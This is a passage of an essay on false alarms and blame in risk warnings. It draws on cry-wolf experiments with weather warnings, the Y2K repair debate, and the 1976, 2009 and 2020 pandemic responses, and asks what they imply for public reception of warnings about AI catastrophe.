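Experiments can randomly assign some people to get more false alarms than others, which no weather service can do. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the role of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students got computer advice on whether to salt.

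One version of the aid recommended salt on the 45 nights when the costs justified it, and 29 of these (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious version recommended salt on 56 nights, with 38 false alarms (68%). According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), students with the more cautious aid trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and made decisions that lost them money. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate and called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

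The cautious aid made only a small mistake. It recommended salt on 11 extra nights, and frost came on two of them, so following the extra advice would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000. Students had good reason to be indifferent to those 11 recommendations, but no good reason to trust the other 45 less. However, Lim and colleagues note that making false alarms rarer than the costs justified did not significantly improve how well students followed the advice.

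Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, separated false alarms from missed ones in a larger experiment. They recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play ten rounds, each representing a season. Participants had 500 points each season and would lose them all if the climate was extreme and they had not bought protection. They saw a forecast giving the probability of an extreme season, plus a warning if it was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for protection. One randomly chosen season determined their bonus, at 100 points to the pound.

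For nine seasons, a third of the participants got accurate forecasts, a third got forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third got forecasts that often understated it. In the tenth season everyone got accurate forecasts, so any remaining difference between the groups came from their earlier experience.

| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer with no warning |
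|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to missed alarms | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms lowered the amount people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%, which is a small cry-wolf effect. False alarms from the first three seasons had about as much effect as those from the last three. Missed alarms made people pay more whether or not they got a warning, and recent ones had the most effect.

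The people who had seen many false alarms arguably reacted too little. In their first nine seasons, a warning meant on average only about a 43% chance of an extreme season, compared with about 72% for people with accurate forecasts. Someone who knew this and wanted the most points on average would have offered about 220 points after a warning instead of about 360, a drop of 140. Each participant saw only about seven warnings, too few to learn the exact figures, so a smaller drop was reasonable, but the actual drop was only 25 points.

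### Why the results differ

The table puts the five studies side by side.

| Study | Difference in false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratios in different areas | More deaths and injuries where ratios were high |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratios in different counties | Less protective action where ratios were high |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratios in different counties | No link with protective action |
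| LeClerc and Joslyn | 68% of recommendations against 64% | Lower trust, less compliance, worse decisions |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | About 58% of warnings against 25% | Slightly less spending on protection |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Studies that ask people how many false alarms they get largely measure trust, as the wild guesses suggest, while studies that use official records measure something residents don't know. It is therefore puzzling that official ratios predicted behaviour in the telephone interviews. People might learn from experience without being able to state what they have learned, as a driver brakes early at a bad junction without knowing its accident rate. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as wealth or how people usually hear warnings. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues used random assignment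 because they thought field studies could not rule this out.

A cry-wolf effect is probably easier to produce in a laboratory than with real storm warnings. A student in the road-salting experiment who salts a road unnecessarily loses money and sees the loss on a screen. After a real tornado warning, the Weather Service sends no message saying that the alarm was false or why. The student also has no family to protect, and in the telephone interviews, people with children at home were much more likely to have acted on a warning.

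#### Near misses and broken sirens

Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises agencies to explain after a false alarm why the event did not happen, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning. Agencies especially need to explain a false alarm in sunny weather, because one under a black sky already looks like a near miss.

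Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies downstream of a large dam. Nautilus reports that in July 2020 a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to evacuate. Residents sat in traffic believing they were about to drown. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident, and it went off falsely seven more times in the next four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she admitted this was probably wrong.

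This is a much stronger cry-wolf effect than any in the tornado studies, and a reasonable one. The loudspeaker announced a breach, not a 10% chance of one, so each false alarm showed that the system was broken. Even so, the town's senior centre used the experience to improve its evacuation plans.

Habit also affects how people respond. Carnation had tested its siren every Wednesday at noon for decades, so residents had learned to ignore it at that hour and fear it at any other. Families in tornado country have had many chances to practise going to a safe room, which may keep them responding through a run of false alarms that would discourage someone who had to decide what to do each time.

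### Forecasts that give the probability

A plain tornado warning is the same whether the chance of a tornado is 10% or 70%. When LeClerc and Joslyn also showed students the probability of frost beside the advice, the students followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Insurance Journal reports that this helped more than reducing false alarms. Someone who has read that the chance of frost is 30% isn't surprised by a night without it. Likewise, participants in the ten-season game responded much more strongly to the stated probability than to their history of false alarms.

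In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) compared the ordinary warning area with five versions that showed the chance of a tornado. People who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, though colour-coded maps caused some misunderstandings. When the warning area included every place with at least a 10% chance, they made more correct decisions about sheltering where the chance was high but fewer where it was low, so overall they did no better than people with the ordinary warning. When the boundary was 30%, they did better than people with the ordinary warning.

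Giving a probability of 10% may therefore preserve trust but still discourage people from acting when precautions would be worthwhile. In interviews from the same study, people who had lived through tornadoes said they wouldn't take shelter at 10% but would look for more information and tell others. That may be a sensible response to a danger hours or years away, but it is less useful when a tornado is ten minutes away.

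### The wet bias

Weather forecasters also respond to blame, sometimes by warning too much. In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver describes how commercial forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, a habit known as the wet bias. When the Weather Channel, an American television network, said there was a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The National Weather Service's rain forecasts were much better calibrated.

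Silver's explanation is that viewers blame the two kinds of error unequally. They curse the forecaster when it rains on a picnic after a dry forecast, but enjoy the sunshine when a wet forecast turns out wrong. A company that depends on keeping viewers therefore gains by overstating the chance of rain. The lost accuracy shows up only in formal scoring, which viewers never do. On days with a true 5% chance of rain, an honest forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0475, while one who says 20% averages 0.07, which is nearly 50% worse.

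Viewers forgive forecasters for overstating the chance of rain (the "wet bias") because carrying an umbrella is easy and sunshine is a pleasant surprise. Sheltering from a tornado for half an hour is more disruptive, but people still mostly report relief when the tornado doesn't come. The more disruptive a precaution is, the less likely relief is to outweigh annoyance, so someone who asks a city to evacuate can't count on the same forgiveness.

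### From tornadoes to rare dangers

Many of the conditions that protect tornado forecasters are missing when someone warns of a danger that has never happened. A county in the American South-East gets two or three tornado warnings a year, so even careless residents get some sense of how reliable the warnings are. People who warn about an AI catastrophe have no such track record. Lim told Nautilus that people's response to a tornado alarm in a place used to tornadoes may be a poor guide to how they would react to an unprecedented dam breach.

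A closer comparison is the false alert in January 2018 that told everyone in Hawaii a ballistic missile was on its way. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. Afterwards, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. A single shocking false alarm can make people lose trust or prepare better, and we can't tell which reaction will be more common from the average response to repeated tornado warnings.

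Fast feedback also matters because the relief that Lim and colleagues measured comes when the warning ends and the family leaves the bathroom. A warning about the next ten years has no such moment. People live with it, pay less and less attention, and may later remember it mainly as something that didn't happen.

Tornado warnings also come from a public agency that most people have no reason to suspect of selling anything. Warnings about AI come from companies, academics and campaigners, and many listeners distrust at least one of these. If people's impression of a forecaster's record mostly reflects their trust in the forecaster, as the telephone interviews suggest, then people who already distrust AI companies will tend to think the companies have often raised false alarms, however many they have actually raised. Even residents who had received a dozen recent local warnings were wrong by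 almost fifty points. The public is unlikely to judge the record of AI warnings more accurately, since those warnings differ in what they predict and by when.

Any kind of warning involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed disasters, though. If AI researchers responded to ridicule by demanding stronger evidence before they spoke, they would be accepting a greater risk of missed disasters in exchange for fewer false alarms, as tornado forecasters did in 2012.

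## Was the year 2000 computer disaster averted or never coming?

Warnings about computers and the year 2000 (Y2K) led companies and governments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs worked or there had never been much to repair. Tornado warnings don't leave this doubt when no tornado comes, because a warning has no effect on the storm.

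### The fault and the warnings

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits and wrote 1998 as 98. They expected owners to replace the machines before this mattered, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But many of the programs were still running in the 1990s, and they would treat the year 00 as 1900. The Los Angeles Times' *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions* describes a video shop in New York State whose computer treated a film as a hundred years overdue and charged the customer $91,250.

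Payrolls, pensions and bank transfers relied on the same kind of date subtraction, and their errors would have been more difficult to undo than a wrong shop bill. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and telephone exchanges, which were harder to find and repair. If enough of these chips stopped at midnight, the failures might set off others.

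John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, later said experts had convinced him in 1998 that the world as we knew it would end if people did nothing more. The warning was conditional, and officials grew calmer as the repairs progressed. In early 1999, according to Internet Scout's summary of its report, the Senate committee expected "a bump in the road" and no long breakdown of essential services. That December, Government Executive (1999) reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations, expected only a moderate impact. A British leaflet quoted in BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* reassured householders that lawn mowers and hedge trimmers were safe.

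Popular warnings often didn't mention that repairs could prevent the disaster. Some writers predicted the end of the world as we know it, whatever the programmers did, and a minority of the public stored bottled water and canned food. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that these writers helped officials present a vast repair programme as the sensible middle course.

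The officials were too pessimistic about other countries, though. In November 1999 a semi-official British body told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some places. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports that on 28 December, 70% of Americans thought major problems were likely abroad, while 37% thought they were likely at home.

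#### What the repairs cost

People did not agree on how to estimate the cost. One common method was to allow a dollar for each line of code. The estimates below come from the Senate committee's final report, except the last, which comes from the Cooperation Center.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | American government and business | about $100 billion |
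| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organizations worldwide | $200 billion |

Many companies replaced old systems rather than repairing them, and the totals probably include a good deal of spending on new equipment that companies would have bought within a few years anyway.

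### From relief to talk of a hoax

CBS News' *Americans OK With Y2K* reports a telephone poll of 707 adults on 2 January 2000. In it, 63% attributed the lack of trouble to the time and effort spent fixing the problems, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with.

The complaints had already started. *When does the new millennium begin?* (Karl, 2000) quoted a writer for the *Sydney Morning Herald* who asked, "Can we get a refund?" The New Zealand Herald found websites full of people saying they had been tricked, and one site that was "accepting apologies for Y2K". By 6 January, *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) was answering claims that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had invented the scare. A week later, Goodwin's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported that American businesses were threatening to sue their suppliers and that disappointed fanatics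 had sent computer experts death threats. In The Caterer's *Hoteliers angry over millennium bug hype* (2000), the manager of a luxury London hotel, who had spent almost £500,000 on precautions, said there should be major lawsuits.

These were the most outspoken people, and the polls do not show that most of the public agreed with them that month. But opinion later turned against the repairs. In January 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K, and 68% called it "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", while 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. The two polls are hard to compare, because YouGov offered no good answer for someone who thought the bug was both real and exaggerated, and its youngest respondents had been about five in 1999. Still, a shift from two to one in favour of the repairs to almost five to one against is too big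 for wording alone to explain.

People also seem to have misremembered their own fears within days. In the CBS poll, about a quarter said they had stocked up on food or water, but only 16% said they had been very or somewhat worried about serious problems. Some may have stocked up as a precaution without being very worried, but the 16% figure still looks like hindsight bias, especially since more than twice as many had told Gallup five days earlier that major problems at home were likely.

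Although YouGov's respondents tended to think that time and money had been wasted, more of them approved than disapproved of how the government and companies had handled the problem.

### The case that repairs prevented a disaster

Faults that engineers found before the deadline are better evidence than the quiet night, because nobody has to imagine what would have happened without repairs. According to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, an American missile warning system malfunctioned about seven years before the deadline when operators turned its clocks forward to 1 January 2000. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer written soon after the date, describes an American state that left three of its computers unrepaired, all of which shut down when they reached the new year. In surveys before the deadline, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, though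 the public had noticed almost none of them.

Other evidence comes from systems that failed in January. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of reported faults. A military intelligence satellite system went down, a hospital in Egypt had trouble with dialysis machines, prison door systems failed in British Columbia, and $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, arrived a day late. The committee could not verify every report or be sure that Y2K was the cause. Repairs caused some of the faults. For example, a software update filled the government pages of Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors.

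How serious these failures sound depends on who describes them. Goodwin wrote that safety systems had failed at ten nuclear power stations worldwide, while the Senate committee listed seven plants with minor glitches in systems unrelated to safety. Engineers fixed most faults within hours or days. Defenders of the repairs say this was possible because staff had already dealt with the worst problems and were standing by for the rest. Critics can reply that the faults were easy to fix.

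The night was also an unusually easy test because many organizations had shut their equipment down. According to Umpleby (2001), one report put electricity use at a third of its normal level, so operators had plenty of spare supply when some power equipment failed.

The people who had organized the repairs were sure they had been necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had spent a year passing information between officials in more than 170 countries, concluded that Y2K would have seriously disrupted finance, health and government services if people had ignored it. The Senate committee judged the effort justified by the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair standard, but both bodies were evaluating their own work. The committee also reported that experts in late 1998 projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after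 much testing, the projection was 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. The most frightening part of the warning had therefore turned out to be mostly wrong before the deadline.

### The case that people overreacted

Quiggin published his doubts in an Australian newspaper in September 1999, so they were not a product of hindsight. He did not deny that the fault existed, but he proposed repairing only the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixing everything else only if it broke, a policy known as fix on failure.

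His main evidence is that people who prepared little suffered little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian engineers worked only on critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even that work was inadequate. Eastern Europe and poorer countries had more pressing worries and did almost nothing. Schools and small firms in many countries did not prepare either. All of them reopened in January with few or no problems.

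Quiggin also used evidence from before the deadline. Some failures should have appeared early, because accounting programs process future dates and many organizations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner, a research company, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many from 2000 onwards. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

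Because 1999 had passed without a critical failure, it was sensible to expect few afterward, but not safe to rely on it. If the true average for 1999 had been three critical failures, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, and five or six could have followed. The year also tested accounting programs more than embedded chips, whose failures Gartner expected to peak at midnight on New Year's Eve. Only the separate tests of the chips could show whether they would fail.

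Quiggin argues that so many organizations spent so much because managers risked blame only for doing too little. A manager who proposed waiting would gain little by being right and might be sued if anything broke, while one who proposed repairing everything was safe because a quiet January could always be credited to the repairs. Quiggin found no lawsuits against anyone who had overspent. Grace worries that experts keep quiet because they fear blame for a false alarm, but in this case fear of blame for a missed disaster pushed people towards spending too much.

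#### The late starters

Defenders of the repairs say Italy and the small firms were safe only because others had done the work. The Conversation points out that software makers distributed corrections worldwide, so even people who did nothing received them. Late starters could also use better tools. The Cooperation Center reports that repairing a line of business code cost $1–2 in 1996 and that experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few pennies as programmers automated the work. Early testers had also identified the kinds of equipment at risk, so nobody needed to search every lift and power station again.

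Some of the late starters had also done more than critics thought. Newspapers said that Italy had spent only £1.6 million, but according to Gartner that figure covered only the running of the country's coordinating office, not the billions that Italian companies and government departments had spent. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign branches, and that many countries set their computers' clocks back, which hid the fault temporarily.

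Quiggin thinks this reply concedes too much. He argues that if engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, no country could have borrowed the results, and that if borrowing did work, Australia should have copied Italy and waited. The first point is a strong argument against the hunt for faulty chips. The second holds for any one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no corrections to borrow.

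### Comparing those who acted with those who did not

To judge a conditional warning, people need to compare places that acted with similar places that did not, and look for faults found before the deadline. Both are possible for Y2K, which is rare for a prevented disaster, but the comparisons are fair only under certain conditions.

Comparing places that prepared with places that did not shows whether the preparation mattered only if both faced the same danger and the second group really did nothing. Paraguay ran its water and electricity largely by hand, so its quiet January is weak evidence about why New York's was quiet. Italy is a much better comparison because it was a rich country full of computers, but it did some preparation.

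Countries' year 2000 results can be compared only if faults were counted in the same way. According to *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan required institutions even in its remotest regions to report any possible glitch, while most other countries may have asked only for serious ones. A reader who counted reported faults would conclude that Japan had done badly. Officially, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although news services had found many.

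One comparison suggests that preparation helped. The Senate committee listed computer trouble at more than 15% of small businesses in France and about 5% of private firms in Britain, where the government had campaigned much harder. This evidence is weak because the surveys covered different kinds of firms and may have defined trouble differently, and even in France the failures did not become a disaster.

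The comparisons also give different answers for different parts of the warning.

| Part of the warning | Found before the deadline | What happened to the unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Business and government software will fail | Unrepaired machines malfunctioned in tests | Many faults, mostly brief |
| Embedded chips will stop power and telephones | Projected failure rate fell to 0.001% | No lasting breakdown of essential services |
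| Small firms are in danger | Most companies had glitches that nobody else noticed | Few reported trouble |

The Cooperation Center later said that too few people had asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. Engineers had correctly identified the fault but were often wrong about the harm it would do. When a chip "failed," it often just gave managers a wrong date while the power stayed on.

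Large organizations probably needed to repair their main business systems, but much of the other work was probably unnecessary. On 3 January 2000, International Data Corporation estimated that the United States had wasted $31–41 billion, between a quarter and a third of what it estimated the country had spent. Quiggin puts the waste at more than half. Nobody can say which estimate is closer, because governments never studied the question properly. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

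### Y2K as an argument against other warnings

People soon used the quiet January of 2000 against other experts. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) says that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K warnings in 1999, then regularly cited them as a false alarm. The IPA, an Australian think tank, started doing this on 15 January 2000. Opponents of vaccination have also used the argument. Michael Mandel, then chief economist of *Business Week*, worried in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that people would dismiss the next warning of disaster as hype. This is a cry-wolf effect that spreads from one subject to another, though these examples show only that campaigners hoped the argument would work, not that it changed anyone's behaviour.

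In 2026, critics of AI warnings compared them to Y2K. Writing from the left in August, Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepted that the bug was real but argued that fear of it had created a spending frenzy, and that corporations were now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. On 10 September the programmer and blogger Daniel Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, called the claim that AI might soon kill us all vague and unfalsifiable, and cited the Y2K bug. On 16 September Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, wrote in a conservative outlet that much circumstantial evidence suggested someone had planned the AI panic, but admitted there was no direct proof.

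The comparison to Y2K supports dismissing AI warnings only if the Y2K response was an overreaction. If the repairs prevented serious trouble, the comparison is a reason to start work on AI. The best version of the comparison makes a narrower claim, that experts who understood computers well overestimated how far a failure would spread. After the date passed, the Cooperation Center's director admitted that infrastructure was "more resilient than we understood it to be". Marcus similarly complains that predictions of extinction from AI skip steps.

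Those who take the AI warnings seriously can reply that Y2K had a deadline and a known fix. The Australian Treasury, quoted in The Canberra Times, noted at the time that firms knew exactly when trouble would come and could plan for it. Quiggin himself writes that a complete solution was feasible except for chips, though very expensive. Programmers knew what a correct date looked like and could set a clock forward to check a repair. No one knows when an AI catastrophe would come, if it ever does, and Marcus says safety research has not solved the central problem. Researchers can test the AI systems they have, but they can't yet observe what a far more capable one would do.

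These differences would make an AI disaster harder to prevent than Y2K, but they are not evidence that one is coming. They also remove most of the ways to find out whether the warnings are right. Without a deadline, there is no set date on which to compare those who prepared with those who did not. If the danger is human extinction, researchers also could not use an unprepared country for comparison, as they could use Italy for Y2K, because a machine built in one country would threaten people everywhere. For smaller harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, they could still compare countries that acted with countries that waited.

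Fix on failure also doesn't carry over to the extinction warnings, because nobody would be left to make the repairs. A company with a broken payroll program, by contrast, can pay its staff by hand for a week. Quiggin recommended fix on failure for systems that people could repair after they broke, and made an exception for the few that could not be allowed to stop. He also argued that when people doubt whether a risk is real, they should consider how bad the worst outcome would be, without trying to reduce every risk to zero.

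## How pandemic experts are blamed for warning too much and too little

Quiggin argued that managers who prepared for the year 2000 computer bug risked blame only for doing too little. Public health officials can be blamed for doing too much or too little. Critics have accused them of spending too much in 1976 on a flu epidemic that never came, of exaggerating a pandemic in 2009, and of acting too late against Covid-19 in 2020. These cases help show whether people blame experts for judging a danger badly or only for how things turned out.

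### 1976: a vaccine for an epidemic that never came

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died after leaving his sickbed for an overnight hike. Laboratories found he had swine flu, a virus related to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Thirteen men fell ill with swine flu, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. Investigators found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else.

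In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, used files and interviews to reconstruct what the government did next. They found that the official description of the danger grew more alarming within days, although nobody had any new evidence.

| Date in March 1976 | Speaker | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most members of the government's vaccine advisory committee, privately | A 2–20% chance of an epidemic |
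| 13th | David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), in a memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15th | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24th | President Gerald Ford, to the press | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic unless the country acted |

The advisers revealed their percentages only later, when Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them. The percentages covered only the chance that the virus would spread, not how deadly it would be, and few of the advisers expected it to be as severe as in 1918. Mathews wrote his note as if an epidemic that severe were certain. If an epidemic had a 2% chance of happening and a 2% chance of matching 1918, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 1 in 2,500.

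Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, refused on principle to give politicians a probability. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg write that many doctors thought it unprofessional to put figures on a judgement that no laboratory could confirm, and feared that the public would misunderstand them. When Mathews asked for the probability, an official replied that it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean it was above zero, which was enough for him. He thought no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

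The probability was "unknown" in March and still unknown in July, so Ford had no number to revise, even though months without another outbreak should have lowered anyone's estimate.

Sencer had also combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers had to order eggs within about two weeks to grow enough vaccine by autumn, but nobody had to decide that soon whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, asked when they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to work, while air travelers can spread flu across the country in days.

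Fear of blame was one reason for their haste. CDC staff expected the public to be furious if a pandemic came and people couldn't get vaccinated, and to accuse them of "crying wolf" if one didn't. One official warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would conclude that the government had done nothing. Ford's aides worried that Sencer's memo would leak if the president rejected it, and one called it "a gun to our head".

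#### The programme's collapse

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Officials had discussed this beforehand but had not told the public, partly because they feared it would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

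In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among people who had been vaccinated. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, although the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying about 1 in 2 million. For the roughly 40 million civilians vaccinated, that implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Only one American caught swine flu that autumn without a clear link to pigs. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed it on that scale.

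In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed David Sencer as director of the Center for Disease Control. Califano said he wanted to choose his own director, and Sencer had held the post for more than ten years, but officials also thought the swine flu vaccine programme had weakened his position. The news got out while Sencer was presenting the agency's advice at a public meeting, and reporters concluded that Califano was sacrificing him over the programme. A leading epidemiologist complained that Sencer had lost his job for carrying it out.

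#### Whether the programme was a mistake

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government was right to respond but wrong to vaccinate everyone without evidence that the virus was spreading. Their argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because almost all the experts had told Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not, so he should have planned for side effects, lawsuits and lost trust if no pandemic came. Neustadt and Fineberg would have accepted mass vaccination if Sencer had tied it to a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

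A rough calculation shows why the decision was still hard. A 1-in-2,500 chance of Mathews's million deaths equals 400 expected deaths. At the risk later measured for Guillain-Barré syndrome, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. Even at such long odds, vaccinating everyone might have prevented more deaths than it caused, if the vaccine worked well. Storing the vaccine would have avoided the side effects, but it would have kept most of the benefit only if health workers could have injected it quickly once the virus reappeared. Sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and finished the job within two months, which Sencer's staff would have called too slow.

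The programme also needed the public to take part. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet calculated in 1976 that, at a 10% chance of an epidemic, vaccinating adults of 25 and over would be worth the money if more than 59% accepted. In a Gallup poll that August, 53% of Americans said they intended to get vaccinated, but only about 27% of adults did. By that standard, the programme would not have been worth the money even if the chance of an epidemic really was 10%.

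The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended waiting, which looked wise by the end of the year. But Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that it did so mainly because many member states could not have produced enough vaccine anyway. People who admired WHO's caution gave it too much credit for foresight.

Sencer never accepted that he had been wrong. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argued that overreacting is better than doing too little when lives are at stake. This is a reasonable defence of making the vaccine, but it doesn't explain why the president was told "unknown" when the advisers had numbers in mind.

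### 2009: a pandemic milder than expected

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States, and in June WHO declared a pandemic. Most people who caught it did not need hospital treatment. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger, and health authorities of wasting large sums of public money and frightening Europeans without good reason. They also suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions, because WHO had refused to name the experts on its emergency committee. They feared that people would distrust health advice in a worse pandemic, a cry-wolf effect like the one researchers have looked for in tornado warnings.

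WHO had by then set up an outside committee, chaired by Fineberg, to review its response. In its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee wrote that critics could fairly use only what people had known at the time. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August 2009 scientific advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths, but countries had to order vaccine before anyone could know this.

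The committee also showed that calling the pandemic mild was misleading. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical flu season.

This is a good defence of the alarm in spring 2009 but a weaker defence of what followed. Hospital patients are the sickest of those infected, so their death rate is a poor guide to the average infected person's risk until someone counts the mild cases. The parliamentarians also complained that WHO was slow to revise its view as evidence came in, a criticism that does not rely on hindsight.

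Fineberg's committee accepted some of the other criticisms. WHO had no consistent way to describe how severe the pandemic was. Its official definition of a pandemic depended only on how widely a disease had spread, but WHO also referred to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" on one of its web pages. Many people therefore took a statement about how far the virus had spread as a forecast of mass death. WHO then changed some of its pages without explanation, and critics suspected it of quietly making a pandemic easier to declare.

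WHO did not publish the names of the emergency committee's members until August 2010, after it had declared the pandemic over. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. The reviewers found no evidence that companies had influenced any decision. They also noted that WHO had waited for undeniable spread in several regions before declaring a pandemic, even though some vaccine contracts took effect only on that declaration. The reviewers had some reason to be gentle because WHO had convened them, but they heard evidence in public and listed more than a dozen failings.

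### 2020: Covid-19

In projections published on 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the new coronavirus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. They said this was unlikely, because people would react. They expected that isolating the sick and shielding the old would roughly halve the deaths, and that much stricter measures would prevent most of them.

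Imperial College's March 2020 estimate of 510,000 British deaths assumed that the government would impose no controls and that people would not change their behaviour on their own. Neither condition held, and Britain locked down on 23 March. Two days later Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling, told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might now stay below 20,000. Critics treated this as a humiliating retreat, and many still cite the 510,000 figure as a failed forecast. Ferguson's lower estimate did fail, because far more than 20,000 people died in the first wave.

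The projection of 510,000 British deaths if nothing was done can, like the Y2K warnings, be partly checked by looking at a place that did less. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown. At the projected British death rate, about 80,000 of its ten million people would have died, but the country recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by the end of August 2020. However, the Swedish government banned large gatherings and moved older pupils' lessons online, and many people stayed at home by choice. Sweden therefore does not refute the projection, but it shows that 510,000 was a poor guide to what would happen if a government merely declined to order a lockdown.

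Imperial's projection can also be checked against the death rate among people who caught the virus, which Imperial had assumed was about 0.9%. An antibody survey in the summer of 2020 found that about 6% of adults in England had been infected, and the researchers estimated that about 0.9% of infected people had died. Imperial also ran that survey, but it measured infections rather than projecting them.

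#### The charge of acting too late

Britain's official inquiry reached a very different verdict from the people who mocked the projection. Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She found that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do.

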